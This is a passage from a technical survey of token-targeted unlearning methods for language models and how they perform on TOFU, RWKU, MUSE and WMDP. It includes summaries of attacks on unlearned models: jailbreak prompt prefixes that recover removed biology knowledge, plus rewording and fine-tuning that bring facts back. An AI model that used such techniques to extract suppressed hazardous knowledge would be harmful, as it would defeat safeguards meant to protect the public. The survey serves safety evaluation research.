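where T is the number of tokens, nᵢ is the expected squared noise from token i, and ρ limits how strongly the noise from different tokens is correlated. If all tokens are about equally noisy, acting on a fifth of them lowers this limit by 80%. If that fifth includes every knowledge-carrying token, the signal stays the same. In an answer of 50 tokens, 10 of which carry the fact, the ratio of signal to noise would rise about fivefold.

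The conclusion depends on few tokens carrying the knowledge. In the medicine label "take one tablet before breakfast and two after dinner", at least six of the nine words matter to the patient, so the same calculation gives an improvement of at most 1.5 times. Missing one of the six would also weaken the signal. Selection should work well if knowledge is concentrated in a few tokens, but the argument includes no evidence that it is. The argument also compares upper limits on the noise, and the actual noise could be well below either limit.

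### ATWU: learning which tokens conflict with the retain set

The usual reason for selecting tokens is to avoid damaging what the model should keep. Yüce and colleagues use that reason as the definition of an informative token. For each token in the forget set they define a retain conflict:

κᵢ = the minimum over all θ of [ (R(θ) − R*) + (ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓ*) ]

Here R(θ) is the retain loss of a model with parameters θ, R* is the lowest retain loss that any parameters can reach, and ℓ* is the lowest possible forget loss. The conflict is the smallest total shortfall that one model can have on the two goals. It is small for "Bergen", because a model that had never seen the biography could do perfectly well on the retain set and still give the word a low probability. For "in" after "grew up", the conflict is large, because a model that gives "in" a low probability there will do badly on other people's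 biographies.

Computing κᵢ directly would require optimizing a whole model for every token, but Yüce and colleagues prove that one joint optimization can replace this. They assume that a model can suppress all the informative tokens together with a conflict of at most ε, while suppressing even one structural token has a conflict of at least ε + δ, where δ > 0. The joint optimization selects a fixed number of tokens, together with model parameters, to minimize the total loss. Adding tokens to a selection never reduces its conflict, so any selection that includes a structural token has a conflict of at least ε + δ, while a selection of only informative tokens has a conflict of at most ε. The best selection therefore contains only informative tokens, as long as there are enough of them to fill it.

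Their method, alternating token-weighted unlearning (ATWU), approximates this optimization. A small scorer multiplies the model's activations at each token by a learned list of numbers and converts the result to a weight between 0 and 1. All the weights start at 0.5. Training then alternates between updating the model and updating the scorer, keeping the other fixed. One penalty pushes weights towards 0 or 1, and another keeps their average near a chosen level. The forget loss has a brake like WGA's, and the learned weight also adjusts the brake to weaken the push on tokens with uncertain scores. No one has to label any tokens or train an assistant model. In one of their examples, the high weights first covered several words of the answer, then gradually narrowed to the author's name, which the question asked for.

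Yüce and colleagues concede that natural language may divide only approximately into informative and structural tokens. The division also depends on the retain set, because suppressing a fact that appears there raises the retain loss. ATWU, like Selective Unlearning's comparison of two assistant models, will therefore tend to treat such a fact as structure. This may be right for general science that the model should keep, but it means the choice of retain set partly determines what counts as hazardous.

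### PALU: acting only on the start of a fact

PALU, the method of Zhai and colleagues, narrows the selection further. Another language model, such as GPT-4, marks the passages in each answer that contain sensitive information, and the forget loss acts only on the first three tokens of each passage. The model being trained must keep its original predictions for ordinary tokens, and no loss applies to the rest of the sensitive passage. The reasoning is that a model writes from left to right, so if it never begins a sensitive name or date, it will not reach the rest.

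At the chosen positions, PALU works on logits, the raw scores that the network computes for every token in the vocabulary before converting them to probabilities. It pulls the 5,000 highest logits towards the average logit, so that thousands of tokens become similarly likely. When Zhai and colleagues applied the loss to only the highest logit, utility fell to about 0.0001. With 5,000 logits, forgetting was almost as strong as with the full vocabulary.

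Acting on more than three tokens per passage also brought almost no gain. But TOFU's facts are mostly short names and phrases, so three tokens may cover much of a typical fact. In a longer passage, the method does not directly suppress the later tokens, so a user who supplied the beginning might still get the end.

### How well the rules find informative words

Researchers have tested the rules against labels that mark the core of each TOFU answer. The measure is again the chance that a rule ranks an informative token above a structural one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The table gives results for three sets of labels. Koh and colleagues used word lists published with SatImp, and then phrases extracted by a language model. Yüce and colleagues used labels from a 2026 study by Zhou and others, and describe them as generated by a language model.

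| Selection rule | Word lists published with SatImp | Phrases extracted by a model | Labels from Zhou and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (WGA) | At or below chance | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| One minus confidence | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Entropy (ETW) | At least 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Nouns | – | – | 0.67–0.68 |
| Two assistant models (Selective Unlearning) | – | – | 0.54–0.63 |
| Learned scorer (ATWU) | – | – | 0.75 |

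WGA scores below chance because it favours confidently predicted tokens, which are mostly structural. The learned scorer does best, but it still ranks the structural token higher about a quarter of the time. Entropy's advantage over confidence depends on the labels, and almost disappears with the labels Yüce and colleagues used.

Deciding which words are informative takes judgement. It is easy for a question about a birthplace, but TOFU also includes a question about how an author's identity has affected the reception of her books. The lists published with SatImp mark "diverse authors", "leaders", "fresh" and "welcome view" in the answer. When Koh and colleagues asked a model for a single short phrase instead, it returned "A role model and fresh perspective". Every rule's score fell close to chance when measured against these automatic labels. Koh and colleagues consider the extracted phrases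 incomplete and prefer the published lists, though they had to correct some of those by hand. If labels differ this much for invented biographies, a score of 0.75 on one set is weak evidence of how well a rule would find the important words in a research paper.

### Why finding the words is not enough

Yüce and colleagues also measured how much forgetting improves when token selection improves. They used a model with about a billion parameters and the TOFU task of forgetting 20 authors. GPT-5.4 mini judged the answers, and in a sample of 440 it agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time. Their forgetting score is the percentage by which unlearning reduces the judge's rating on the forget set, taking the worst result over several wordings of each question. They subtract the percentage loss on the retain set to get a net score. A net score of 100 would mean complete forgetting with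 no loss on the retain set.

The table shows four of their results, which differ in whether training acts on every token or only on the labelled words, and in whether the loss includes a way to limit the unlearning.

| Tokens | Plain gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with a brake |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| Labelled words only | 39.5 | 86.2 |

The result for training on every token with a brake comes from WGA. Although WGA gives informative words less weight, it did slightly better than plain gradient ascent with the correct words supplied. It also beat ETW (39.4), the noun rule (35.4) and Selective Unlearning with two assistant language models (27.2), all of which rank informative tokens more accurately. Selection and the brake each add about 15 points alone, and together they add 61. This is likely because the brake stops training from suppressing the informative words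 much more than necessary, while selection stops it from suppressing the structural ones.

WGA's success is also less strange than its selection score suggests, because the loss pushes harder on less certain tokens even when their weights are smaller. The score measures only the weight p^α, but the push on a token also depends on the gradient of log p. With respect to the token's own logit, that gradient is 1 − p, so the total push on the logit is p^α(1 − p). Suppose memorization has raised "was" to a probability of 0.99 and "June" to 0.95. With α = 5, WGA gives "was" the larger weight, 0.95 against 0.77, but it pushes the logit of "June" about four times as hard, 0.039 against 0.0095.

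The same experiments show that much of ATWU's lead over the other methods comes from how it combines weights and brake, and only part from finding the right words. Its net score was 78.1. When Yüce and colleagues kept the learned weights but used the ordinary brake, the score was 58.5, slightly below SatImp's 60.7. With plain gradient ascent, it was 27.2.

### Results on invented authors

Studies that use TOFU disagree about which method is best, partly because they measure different things. Koh and colleagues used TOFU's statistical test, which compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. With 20 authors to forget, only ETW and NPO passed on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. On the smaller model, ETW reduced utility by 3.5%, compared with 6.6% for NPO. On a 7-billion-parameter model, only NPO passed, with a p-value of 0.47 compared with 0.01 for ETW.

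Koh and colleagues also checked the probability of the informative tokens. On the smallest model, the average was 0.957 before unlearning and 0.415 in the retrained model. ETW also brought it to 0.415, while plain gradient ascent left it at 0.578. This is good evidence that ETW can come close to the retrained model in some settings. It doesn't contradict ETW's modest score in Yüce and colleagues' comparison, because a model can match the retrained model's probabilities on the original questions and still answer a reworded one correctly. Koh and colleagues also chose every method's settings using the same measures they report, so their figures show each method at its best.

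Wu and Zhou tested selection more directly by running each forget loss with and without it. They measured extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer one must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. A value of 1 means the question alone is enough. Before unlearning, Llama 2 7B scored 0.81 on the forget set and 0.84 on the retain set. Plain gradient ascent lowered these values to 0.16 and 0.42, while restricting it to the top 20% of tokens gave 0.07 and 0.63. Selection also improved both numbers for WGA, NPO and RMU, although the gain for WGA was small. The improvement over sequence-level unlearning is clear, but even with selection the model lost a good deal of what it should have kept. The soft weights were less reliable. With NPO, they reduced TOFU's overall utility score from 0.60 to 0.55.

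PALU had the best results in Zhai and colleagues' comparison, where the task was to forget 10 authors. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, its p-value in the TOFU test was 0.92, against 0.72 for the next best method, and its utility was 0.616, against 0.632 for the retrained model. The 28% improvement they report in p-value means little, because any value well above 0.05 shows only that the test found no difference from the retrained model. A difference did appear in their version of a common privacy test, which uses a model's loss to guess whether it trained on a text. The retrained model scored 0.36 and PALU scored 0.14, so the forget set looked less familiar to the unlearned model than ordinary unseen text. This suggests over-unlearning, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that PALU puts suppression ahead of matching the retrained model.

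Yüce and colleagues made the widest comparison, tuning each method with the same search procedure. The table gives net scores for making an 8-billion-parameter model forget 20 invented authors and a smaller model forget ten real people from RWKU.

| Method | Type | TOFU | RWKU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | Sequence-level | 22.4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | Sequence-level | 43.0 | 8.5 |
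| RMU | Sequence-level | 85.9 | Not tested |
| JensUn | Sequence-level | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| WGA | Confidence weights | 62.1 | 51.9 |
| SatImp | Confidence weights | 75.6 | 48.0 |
| ATWU | Learned weights | 91.7 | 58.7 |

ATWU came first on both benchmarks. JensUn, a sequence-level method with a different kind of loss, was close behind on TOFU but badly damaged the model's general writing, as a judge rarely preferred its answers to the original model's. RMU avoided this damage and, although it treats every token alike, beat every token-targeted method in the table except ATWU. Earlier studies had found RMU weak on TOFU, and Yüce and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning, especially the choice of layer. Some of the reported advantage of token selection may therefore come from poorly tuned competitors.

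ATWU's lead also disappeared when the forget set was small. With only 2 authors to forget, it scored 50.0 on the 8-billion-parameter model, while a method that trains the model to refuse scored 70.6. Yüce and colleagues explain that the scorer has too little to learn from in a set this small. They ran each final evaluation only once, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

### Results on real people and copyrighted text

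Facts about real people are harder to separate from the rest of what a model knows. On RWKU, ATWU's forgetting score was 81.4%, but the model's performance on the facts it was meant to keep fell by 22.7%, compared with 3.5% on TOFU. RWKU supplies no retain set, so Yüce and colleagues used texts about ten other people instead. The larger drop suggests that these texts were a poor substitute for the scattered sources the model had learned from, although the two tests also used different models.

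SHRED, which needs no retain set, also lost general utility. On RWKU, its forgetting measure, which is based on overlap with the correct answers, fell from 80.1 to 27.7, while general utility fell from 63.5 to 56.5. In Hu and colleagues' main table, a simple method that uses a retain set did slightly better on both measures, with 26.5 and 58.2, although they say that SHRED gives the best available trade-off on all four of their benchmarks.

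On MUSE's news articles, SHRED reduced the measure of word-for-word reproduction from 0.584 to 0.202, close to the retrained model's 0.208. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, it reduced the measure of knowledge from 0.594 to 0.237, below the retrained model's 0.289. But the model's knowledge of the material it was meant to keep also fell, by 30% for the news articles and 22% for the books, so selecting the least probable half of the tokens evidently did not isolate what was specific to the forget set.

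A similar loss is not visible in SHRED's utility score on TOFU, which combines several measurements. The score rose slightly after unlearning, from 0.63 to 0.66, but the average probability of correct answers about the retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. Probabilities rose from 0.07 to 0.25 on questions about real authors and from 0.02 to 0.11 on questions about world facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on invented biographies had displaced this general knowledge and that unlearning restored some of it. That may be a benefit, but someone who needed the facts about the retained authors would be worse off.

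### How many tokens to select

Wu and Zhou found that acting on 20% of tokens worked best, whereas Hu and colleagues found that 50 to 75% did. Both tested on TOFU, so the difference cannot come simply from how many words in an answer carry a fact. In Wu and Zhou's test, acting on 10% of tokens left too much knowledge in place, and at 60% the results approached those of sequence-level unlearning. In Hu and colleagues' test, the model kept most of its utility at 10% but forgot little. It forgot the most when the method acted on every token, but it lost enough utility that 50 or 75% was a better compromise.

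Much of the gap probably comes from how the methods treat unselected tokens. TokenUnlearn applies no loss to them, so if it selects the first part of a name and misses the second, the second part can still become less likely as the shared parameters change. SHRED trains the model to keep its original prediction for the second part. Missing a token therefore does more harm in SHRED, and selecting more tokens reduces that risk. SHRED also has to go further down its list to reach most of the facts, because its ranking by probability alone is imprecise.

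The two methods also differ in how an extra token affects training. In TokenUnlearn, each extra token adds to the forget loss, so selecting a larger share also strengthens unlearning unless someone reduces the learning rate. In SHRED, an extra token only changes the target at one position. The studies used different models and measures of forgetting, and neither varied these factors separately. Each percentage is therefore the setting at which one method, with its own errors and loss, worked best on short answers about invented authors, not an estimate of how much of a text carries knowledge.

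## Whether hazardous knowledge sits in a few rare words

Selecting tokens in hazardous texts makes sense only if rare words show what a text is about, they carry its facts, and suppressing them stops a model from using those facts. Each of the first two claims could be true without the next. For example, in the advice "take levothyroxine before breakfast, four hours apart from calcium tablets", the rare name of a common thyroid medicine identifies the topic, but the instructions also depend on ordinary words such as "before". And a model that can no longer process the drug's name properly will fail a question about when to take the drug, even if its weights still link it with an empty stomach.

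The claim about topics has the best support, since search engines have long relied on it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used this kind of search to shortlist 10,000 training texts that might have shaped a given answer. They warn that it misses texts that are abstractly related to the answer but share few words with it. Searching by rare words therefore finds many of the texts on a topic but not all, and could easily miss one that explains a technique in plain language.

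### What a model has to read to learn a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to quiz questions with their training texts. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

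People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that rare facts don't simply make harder questions. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of document counts, removed every document that mentioned both names, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on what was left, about 70% of the original data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents but changed little on those that had few, because the original model had already done badly on them.

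Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of them no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly. This is their most relevant result for token selection. A model can evidently be trained on many texts about Dante and many about Florence without learning that he was born there. It needs texts that connect the two, and texts that contain both names often don't. When the researchers checked 300 documents containing both names by hand, 33% had enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some of it.

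The facts a model knows well are therefore unlikely to depend on the wording of any one document. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, found that such facts are also harder to remove. They trained small models on biographies of 10,000 invented people, showing some biographies ten times as often as others, and then applied unlearning to the answers to questions about these people. In a model with 20 million parameters, the score for naming employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model completed a biography instead of answering a question, it scored about 20 points higher on the people it had seen often. The gap between answering and completing also grew with model size. An experiment with OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, gave a similar result for real facts such as capitals and book authors.

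TOFU adds its facts about invented authors through fine-tuning, a short final round of training, which probably makes them easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that in two models that process images and text, facts from fine-tuning faded sharply during the first pass of unlearning, while facts from pretraining faded much more slowly. Hazardous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so success on TOFU is weak evidence that the same method will remove it.

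### How much each token teaches

Influence functions offer a closer look at which parts of a text matter. They estimate how much the log-probability of a given answer would rise if one more text joined the training data. Grosse and colleagues found a way to compute them for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Each token in a text gives the weights its own small push, so the estimate is a sum over tokens:

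influence of a text ≈ Σ aᵀ M uₜ

Here uₜ is the direction in which training on the prediction at position t pushes the weights, and a is the direction that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. M is a matrix that shrinks movement in directions where a small step changes the model's predictions a lot.

Tokens in the same text differ greatly in how much they contribute. For example, a passage about Thanksgiving was influential for the statement that the first President of the United States was George Washington. Much of its influence came from places where the model had to predict "George" after "President", which fits the idea that names carry the fact.

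However, Grosse and colleagues explain that a token's share of the influence also depends on the tokens before and after it. If a network gathers information about a sentence at its punctuation marks, the influence of a name could be attributed to a comma.

They also found that when nearly all of a text's influence fell on a few tokens, the text often looked irrelevant to the answer. To detect such cases, they took the square root of the sum of the tokens' squared contributions and divided it by the sum of the absolute contributions. This ratio is 1 if one token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do. They treated texts with a ratio above two-thirds as spurious, although they could not tell whether the cause was an error in the method or a real effect. Influence may still be quite uneven in the relevant texts, but the result does not support the idea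 that one or two tokens account for all of it.

A training text had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. A text stating that Bergen was the childhood home of Ilse Varnholt would therefore do little to help a model complete "Ilse Varnholt grew up in", even though it contains both rare words. The influence was also spread over many texts. No single text had an influence above 1 for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. At an influence of 1, one extra copy of the text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

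All of this evidence concerns how models learn ordinary facts, and influence functions are only an approximation. Still, the evidence fits poorly with the claim that rare words carry facts by themselves. Rare words are usually part of the fact, but the model also learns from how a text connects and orders them.

### Unlearning with thirty articles

The main evidence that keywords are enough comes from unlearning experiments on WMDP. Pal and colleagues tested how much of the forget set a method needs. WMDP supplies some 25,000 sensitive documents, but the usual procedure uses only the first 600 biology articles as the full forget set. Pal and colleagues ran RMU and NPO on Zephyr with random samples of these articles. They reported 100 minus the accuracy on WMDP. For RMU, this score was 35.4 before unlearning, 69.5 with the full set and 72.0 with a random 5%. The table gives the accuracies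 in percent, averaged over five samples for the smaller sets.

| Forget set | Biology accuracy, RMU | MMLU, RMU | Biology accuracy, NPO | MMLU, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 64.7 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 58.5 |
| All 600 articles | 30.5 | 57.5 | 25.9 | 52.2 |
| 60 random articles (10%) | 27.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 50.7 |
| 30 random articles (5%) | 28.0 | 56.7 | 27.5 | 54.1 |

Thirty articles worked about as well as 600. The result for computer security was similar. RMU reduced accuracy from 44.5% to 26.4% with the full set and to 26.7% with 5% of it. Pal and colleagues also tried selecting articles by criteria such as how well the model had memorized them, but the gain over random selection was rarely larger than the differences between random samples.

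The smaller sets needed more passes, however. RMU used one pass over the 600 articles, ten over the 60 and twenty over the 30, so the model processed 600 articles each time, counting repeats. With six articles, it needed more than 70 passes. The experiment therefore shows that repeating a few articles can replace training on many different ones, but it doesn't show that unlearning needs less training.

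### Unlearning with keywords alone

To explain why so few articles suffice, Pal and colleagues tested whether the keywords alone would be enough. They had OpenAI's o1 model mark every word related to chemistry, biology or disease, deleted all the other words, and ran RMU on the remaining words in their original order. After 300 passes, the keywords had produced most, but not all, of the effect of the complete articles at every sample size they tried. They also found that a random 5% of the articles contained about 14% of all the keywords, and proposed that this overlap helps to explain why small samples work.

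o1 was instructed to select any word from three broad fields, so in a leaflet for patients it would have picked out harmless words such as "tablet" or "thyroid". The experiment therefore shows that the vocabulary of biology and medicine is enough to trigger most of the effect, but not that a small set of dangerous words is enough.

The unlearned models also stopped writing sensibly about ordinary medicine. Pal and colleagues prompted them with the beginning of a forget-set passage about urinary infections. The model unlearned on all 600 articles produced mostly stray symbols, and the one unlearned on 5% of them produced fragments of several languages. The model unlearned on keywords produced disconnected words in quotation marks, and on a second passage it mainly repeated "were" and "and".

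### Removed knowledge or a broken vocabulary

One explanation for these results is that the knowledge is concentrated in the keywords, so suppressing them removes it. The other is that the model learns to fail whenever the topic's vocabulary appears. The knowledge would then still be in the weights, but the model could not use it to answer.

Pal and colleagues favour the first explanation, that keywords drive the unlearning, and it has some support. The keyword list keeps related names close together and in order, and both Kandpal and colleagues and Grosse and colleagues found this kind of information important. Pal and colleagues also averaged the weights of a model unlearned on a small sample with those of a model unlearned on the full set. The averaged model forgot about as well as either, which suggests that both kinds of unlearning change the model in similar ways. But the changes would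 be similar whether both remove the knowledge or both cause the same breakdown.

The effect seems too large to come from removing particular facts. Thirty articles can hardly state the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, yet accuracy on the whole test fell almost to chance. Deleting everything except keywords also removes much of what a text asserts. It would reduce the advice about levothyroxine to little more than "levothyroxine", "calcium" and "tablets", with nothing about when to take them. Pal and colleagues suspect that the articles are so closely related that unlearning some of them affects the rest. That is probably right, but the most obvious things the articles share are their subject and vocabulary.

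The same thing happened with memorized text. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, the model scored 99.6 out of 100 for word-for-word reproduction before unlearning. RMU on a random 5% of the forget set reduced this to 4.0, although most of the tested passages were presumably not in that sample. The unlearned model was thus worse at continuing the books than a model that had never trained on the forget set, which scored 14.3. The unlearned model's score for knowledge of the material it was meant to keep also fell, from 67.0 to 54.6.

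Jailbreaks give the most direct evidence that the knowledge remained. Pal and colleagues ran an automated search for prompt prefixes that would make the unlearned models answer. These prefixes raised biology accuracy from 30.5% to 52.3% for the model unlearned on all the articles, and from 28.0% to 48.7% for the models unlearned on 5% of them. In both cases, they recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to unlearning. A prefix does not change the weights, so most of that knowledge must still have been in them. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can also restore some of the lost accuracy, sometimes faster if the forget set was small.

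On this evidence, breakdown on the topic's vocabulary is the better explanation, at least for RMU. It also fits RMU's design, which feeds noise to the later layers. Pal and colleagues compared the keywords only with complete articles. It would help to also test the words left after deleting the keywords, because if those had nearly the same effect, the keywords would not be special.

A breakdown can still be useful to a developer, because gibberish doesn't help the user. But it also affects people with ordinary medical questions, and it works only until someone finds a way around it.

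### Selecting a fifth of the tokens

If the hazardous knowledge were in a few tokens, a method that finds them should remove more of it and do less damage. Wu and Zhou tested TokenUnlearn on WMDP. They masked noun phrases in the forget texts instead of nouns in questions, and again selected 20% of the tokens. The table gives accuracies in percent for Qwen-3-8B.

| Method | Biology | Computer security | MMLU |
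|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.9 | 54.3 | 66.3 |
| NPO on every token | 42.6 | 28.0 | 57.1 |
| NPO on selected tokens | 40.8 | 25.4 | 61.6 |
| RMU on every token | 42.4 | 30.2 | 57.5 |
| RMU on selected tokens | 42.0 | 26.2 | 62.3 |

Token selection made little difference to biology accuracy, lowering it by 0.1 to 2.1 points across four forget losses and two models. The gain in utility was larger. With NPO, the drop on MMLU shrank from 9.2 points to 4.7, and RMU showed a similar improvement. This is worthwhile for a developer, who would get the same forgetting with about half the loss of general knowledge. Weaker unlearning alone cannot explain the gain, because accuracy on the hazardous questions fell slightly further.

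The result is less informative about where the knowledge is. The selected tokens may carry most of it, or any fifth of the tokens may be enough. The second possibility is realistic, given that Pal and colleagues could discard 95% of the articles at random. Wu and Zhou compared their selection with training on every token, but telling the two possibilities apart would also require a comparison with a random fifth of the tokens. Even the best biology result for Qwen, 40.8%, was well above chance, so the model kept much of its ability to answer.

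Koh and colleagues compared more ways of weighting tokens on a smaller model, the 3-billion-parameter StableLM Zephyr. Unlearning methods can always remove more knowledge by doing more damage to the model, so for each method they chose a version that scored about 35% on MMLU. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Method | Biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.0 | 35.8 | 45.0 |
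| Gradient ascent on every token | 39.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
| NPO | 37.3 | 30.1 | 35.3 |
| WGA (confidence) | 38.7 | 29.9 | 36.2 |
| SatImp (moderate confidence) | 40.6 | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| Nouns only | 38.6 | 31.3 | 34.3 |
| Named entities only | 36.5 | 28.6 | 35.1 |
| ETW (entropy) | 36.5 | 29.8 | 35.2 |

ETW and a rule that selects named entities tied for the lowest biology accuracy, and the named-entity rule did better than ETW on computer security. NPO, a sequence-level method, was less than one point behind ETW on biology. Entropy had an advantage at finding the important words in answers about invented authors, but that advantage almost disappears here. Either entropy is worse at finding the important words in technical texts, or finding them matters less for this test.

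ETW lowered the model's MMLU score from 45.0% to 35.2%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the model lost about half of its score above chance. On biology it lost about 59%, so its knowledge of dangerous biology fell only slightly more than its general academic knowledge. This is partly because Koh and colleagues fixed the MMLU score at this low level to make the comparison fair. In Wu and Zhou's experiment, which used a different and larger model, NPO on selected tokens removed 69% of the score above chance on biology and 11% on MMLU.

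### Questions the forget texts do not answer

A method that removes only the information in the forget texts can succeed on WMDP only if those texts contain the information needed to answer its questions. Hu and colleagues checked this for SHRED by taking the longer words from each correct answer and searching for them in the forget texts. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security questions.

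Even these figures are too high, because a text can share a word with a question without containing the knowledge needed to answer it. Hu and colleagues inspected five of the matches in computer security. The answer to one question depended on where in a computer's memory to put a safeguard. The shared word was "address", but the matching text was about the addresses of network devices. Another question asked for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out rather than remember. Only one of the five texts contained anything that would help answer its question, and only by analogy.

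From this they estimate that the forget texts teach the answers to 10 to 15% of the computer security questions. One match in five would give about 9%, and the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a third. They did not inspect the biology matches, so the true figure for biology could also be well below 92.9%.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, SHRED reduced computer security accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points, except at settings that ruined the model's general knowledge. They regard WMDP as outside the method's intended scope. On the same Zephyr model, RMU reduced accuracy almost to chance in Pal and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the estimate of 10 to 15% is roughly right, and that the model knew some answers and guessed the rest. Removing the answers to 15% of the questions would then lower its accuracy by at most 11 points, from 44.5% to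 about 33%. RMU lowered it to 26.4%, so on these assumptions it must also have disabled knowledge or reasoning that the forget texts did not teach.

A developer who wants the model to be useless for attacks may welcome this, and Hu and colleagues agree that WMDP remains a reasonable test of a model's capability in a hazardous field. But it is a poor test of where knowledge is located, because a model that never learned the subject and a model that breaks down on its vocabulary would both score about 25%. The correct answer is also among the four options, so the test cannot show whether a model could produce it unaided or put the steps of a procedure in the right order.

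In a more direct test, biosecurity experts would mark the passages that give real help to an attacker, and researchers would measure whether the tokens in those passages have higher surprisal or entropy than the rest. Koh and colleagues and Yüce and colleagues compared token scores using labels for answers about invented authors. Pal and colleagues' keywords cover biology, but a language model selected them by topic rather than hazard.

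## Reworded questions and questions that go through other facts

Many tests of unlearning reuse the questions from the model's forget set. But a user could reword a question, or ask about something that follows from the fact the model was meant to forget. Neither takes technical skill, so if such questions still recover the fact, anyone who uses the model can get it.

### One fact, three questions

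Suppose the forget set contains the question "Where did Ilse Varnholt grow up?" with the answer "Ilse Varnholt grew up in Bergen", and a token-targeted method acts only on "Bergen". The table uses made-up probabilities to show what might happen to three questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Ilse Varnholt grow up? | Bergen | 0.95 | 0.01 |
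| Which town was Ilse Varnholt's childhood home? | Bergen | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| In which country did Ilse Varnholt grow up? | Norway | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The question about her childhood home has the same answer, "Bergen", but the forget loss never applied to "Bergen" after those words. The question about the country has a different answer, "Norway", and nothing in the forget loss lowers the probability of that word. To answer it, the model has to combine her home town with the country the town is in.

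Forgetting can still spread to the other questions because they share parameters with the original. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of "Bergen" in the forget text, and h the gradient of the log-probability of some other answer to some other question. A small unlearning step of size η then changes the other log-probability by about

−η (g · h)

where g · h is large and positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. In that case the other answer becomes less likely too. If they are at right angles, its probability stays the same, and if they point in opposite directions, it rises. How far forgetting spreads therefore depends on how much the model's ways of reaching the two answers have in common, which only experiments can show.

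How far forgetting should spread to related questions is partly a matter of judgement. If text in the retain set describes Ilse Varnholt as a Norwegian novelist, a model retrained without the forget set would also answer "Norway" when asked where she is from. A correct answer is therefore evidence that knowledge survived unlearning only if the retrained model would be less likely to give it.

### Reworded questions

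Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, built the UGBench benchmark to test how far forgetting spreads, and ran 13 unlearning methods on it. Nine of these are gradient ascent, NPO and training the model to say it does not know, each used alone and with each of two kinds of retain loss.

In one of the researchers' examples, the question is which genre an invented author is best known for, and the correct answer is French literature. After unlearning with a method that subtracts an assistant model's predictions, the model answered "travelogue" to the original question but "French literature" to a reworded version.

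The averages are less clear. The table gives the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer, in percent, after unlearning ten TOFU authors from a 7-billion-parameter model. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights.

| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference model | 14.6 | 12.3 |
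| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 90.2 | 64.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| Task vectors | 78.7 | 59.8 |
| PERMU | 39.0 | 31.6 |

Reworded questions had lower scores than the originals, probably because the model had memorized the original pairs more firmly. More importantly, most methods hardly removed the original answers, possibly because Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates so that all methods kept similar utility. The instruction leaves the weights unchanged, so its scores roughly show the starting point. Compared with those scores, gradient ascent lowered the probability by about 7 points on the original questions and 4 on the reworded ones, so the small amount of forgetting carried over only in part.

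PERMU, Wang and colleagues' own method, finds the 40% of tokens in a forget-set example to which the model's output is most sensitive and adds random noise to their input representations. The noise hides what the question is about, so the model predicts from grammar and context. PERMU subtracts a tenth of the model's normal prediction from this noisy one and trains the model towards the result, which lowers the probability of other wordings of the answer as well as the exact one. The tokens it picks tend to be the subject's name, to which the output was on average about twice as sensitive as to other words. PERMU thus acts mainly on the words that identify the subject, whereas most token-targeted methods act on the answer. It made the model forget far more than the other methods did, but reworded answers were still more than twice as likely as in the retrained model.

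### Counting the worst answer

A low average score can hide a surviving fact, because someone who wants it can keep rewording the question until one version works. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) therefore count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every version of the question. They collected 100 questions about five lesser-known historical events, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, had three language models write 15 rewordings of each, and also varied the input format. They used another model to judge the answers, because the usual measure, word overlap, can mark a correct answer as wrong when it is phrased differently.

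Scoring by the worst case instead of a single question raised accuracy by 31% for the original model and by up to 43% after unlearning. In a second test, on ten famous people from RWKU, the increase was 17% for the original model and 6% to 28% for the unlearned models. The table gives worst-case accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean more forgetting.

| Method | Historical events | Famous people |
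|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 2.0 | 22.1 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 50.4 |
| Preference training towards refusal | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| RMU | 12.0 | Not tested |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 6.1 |

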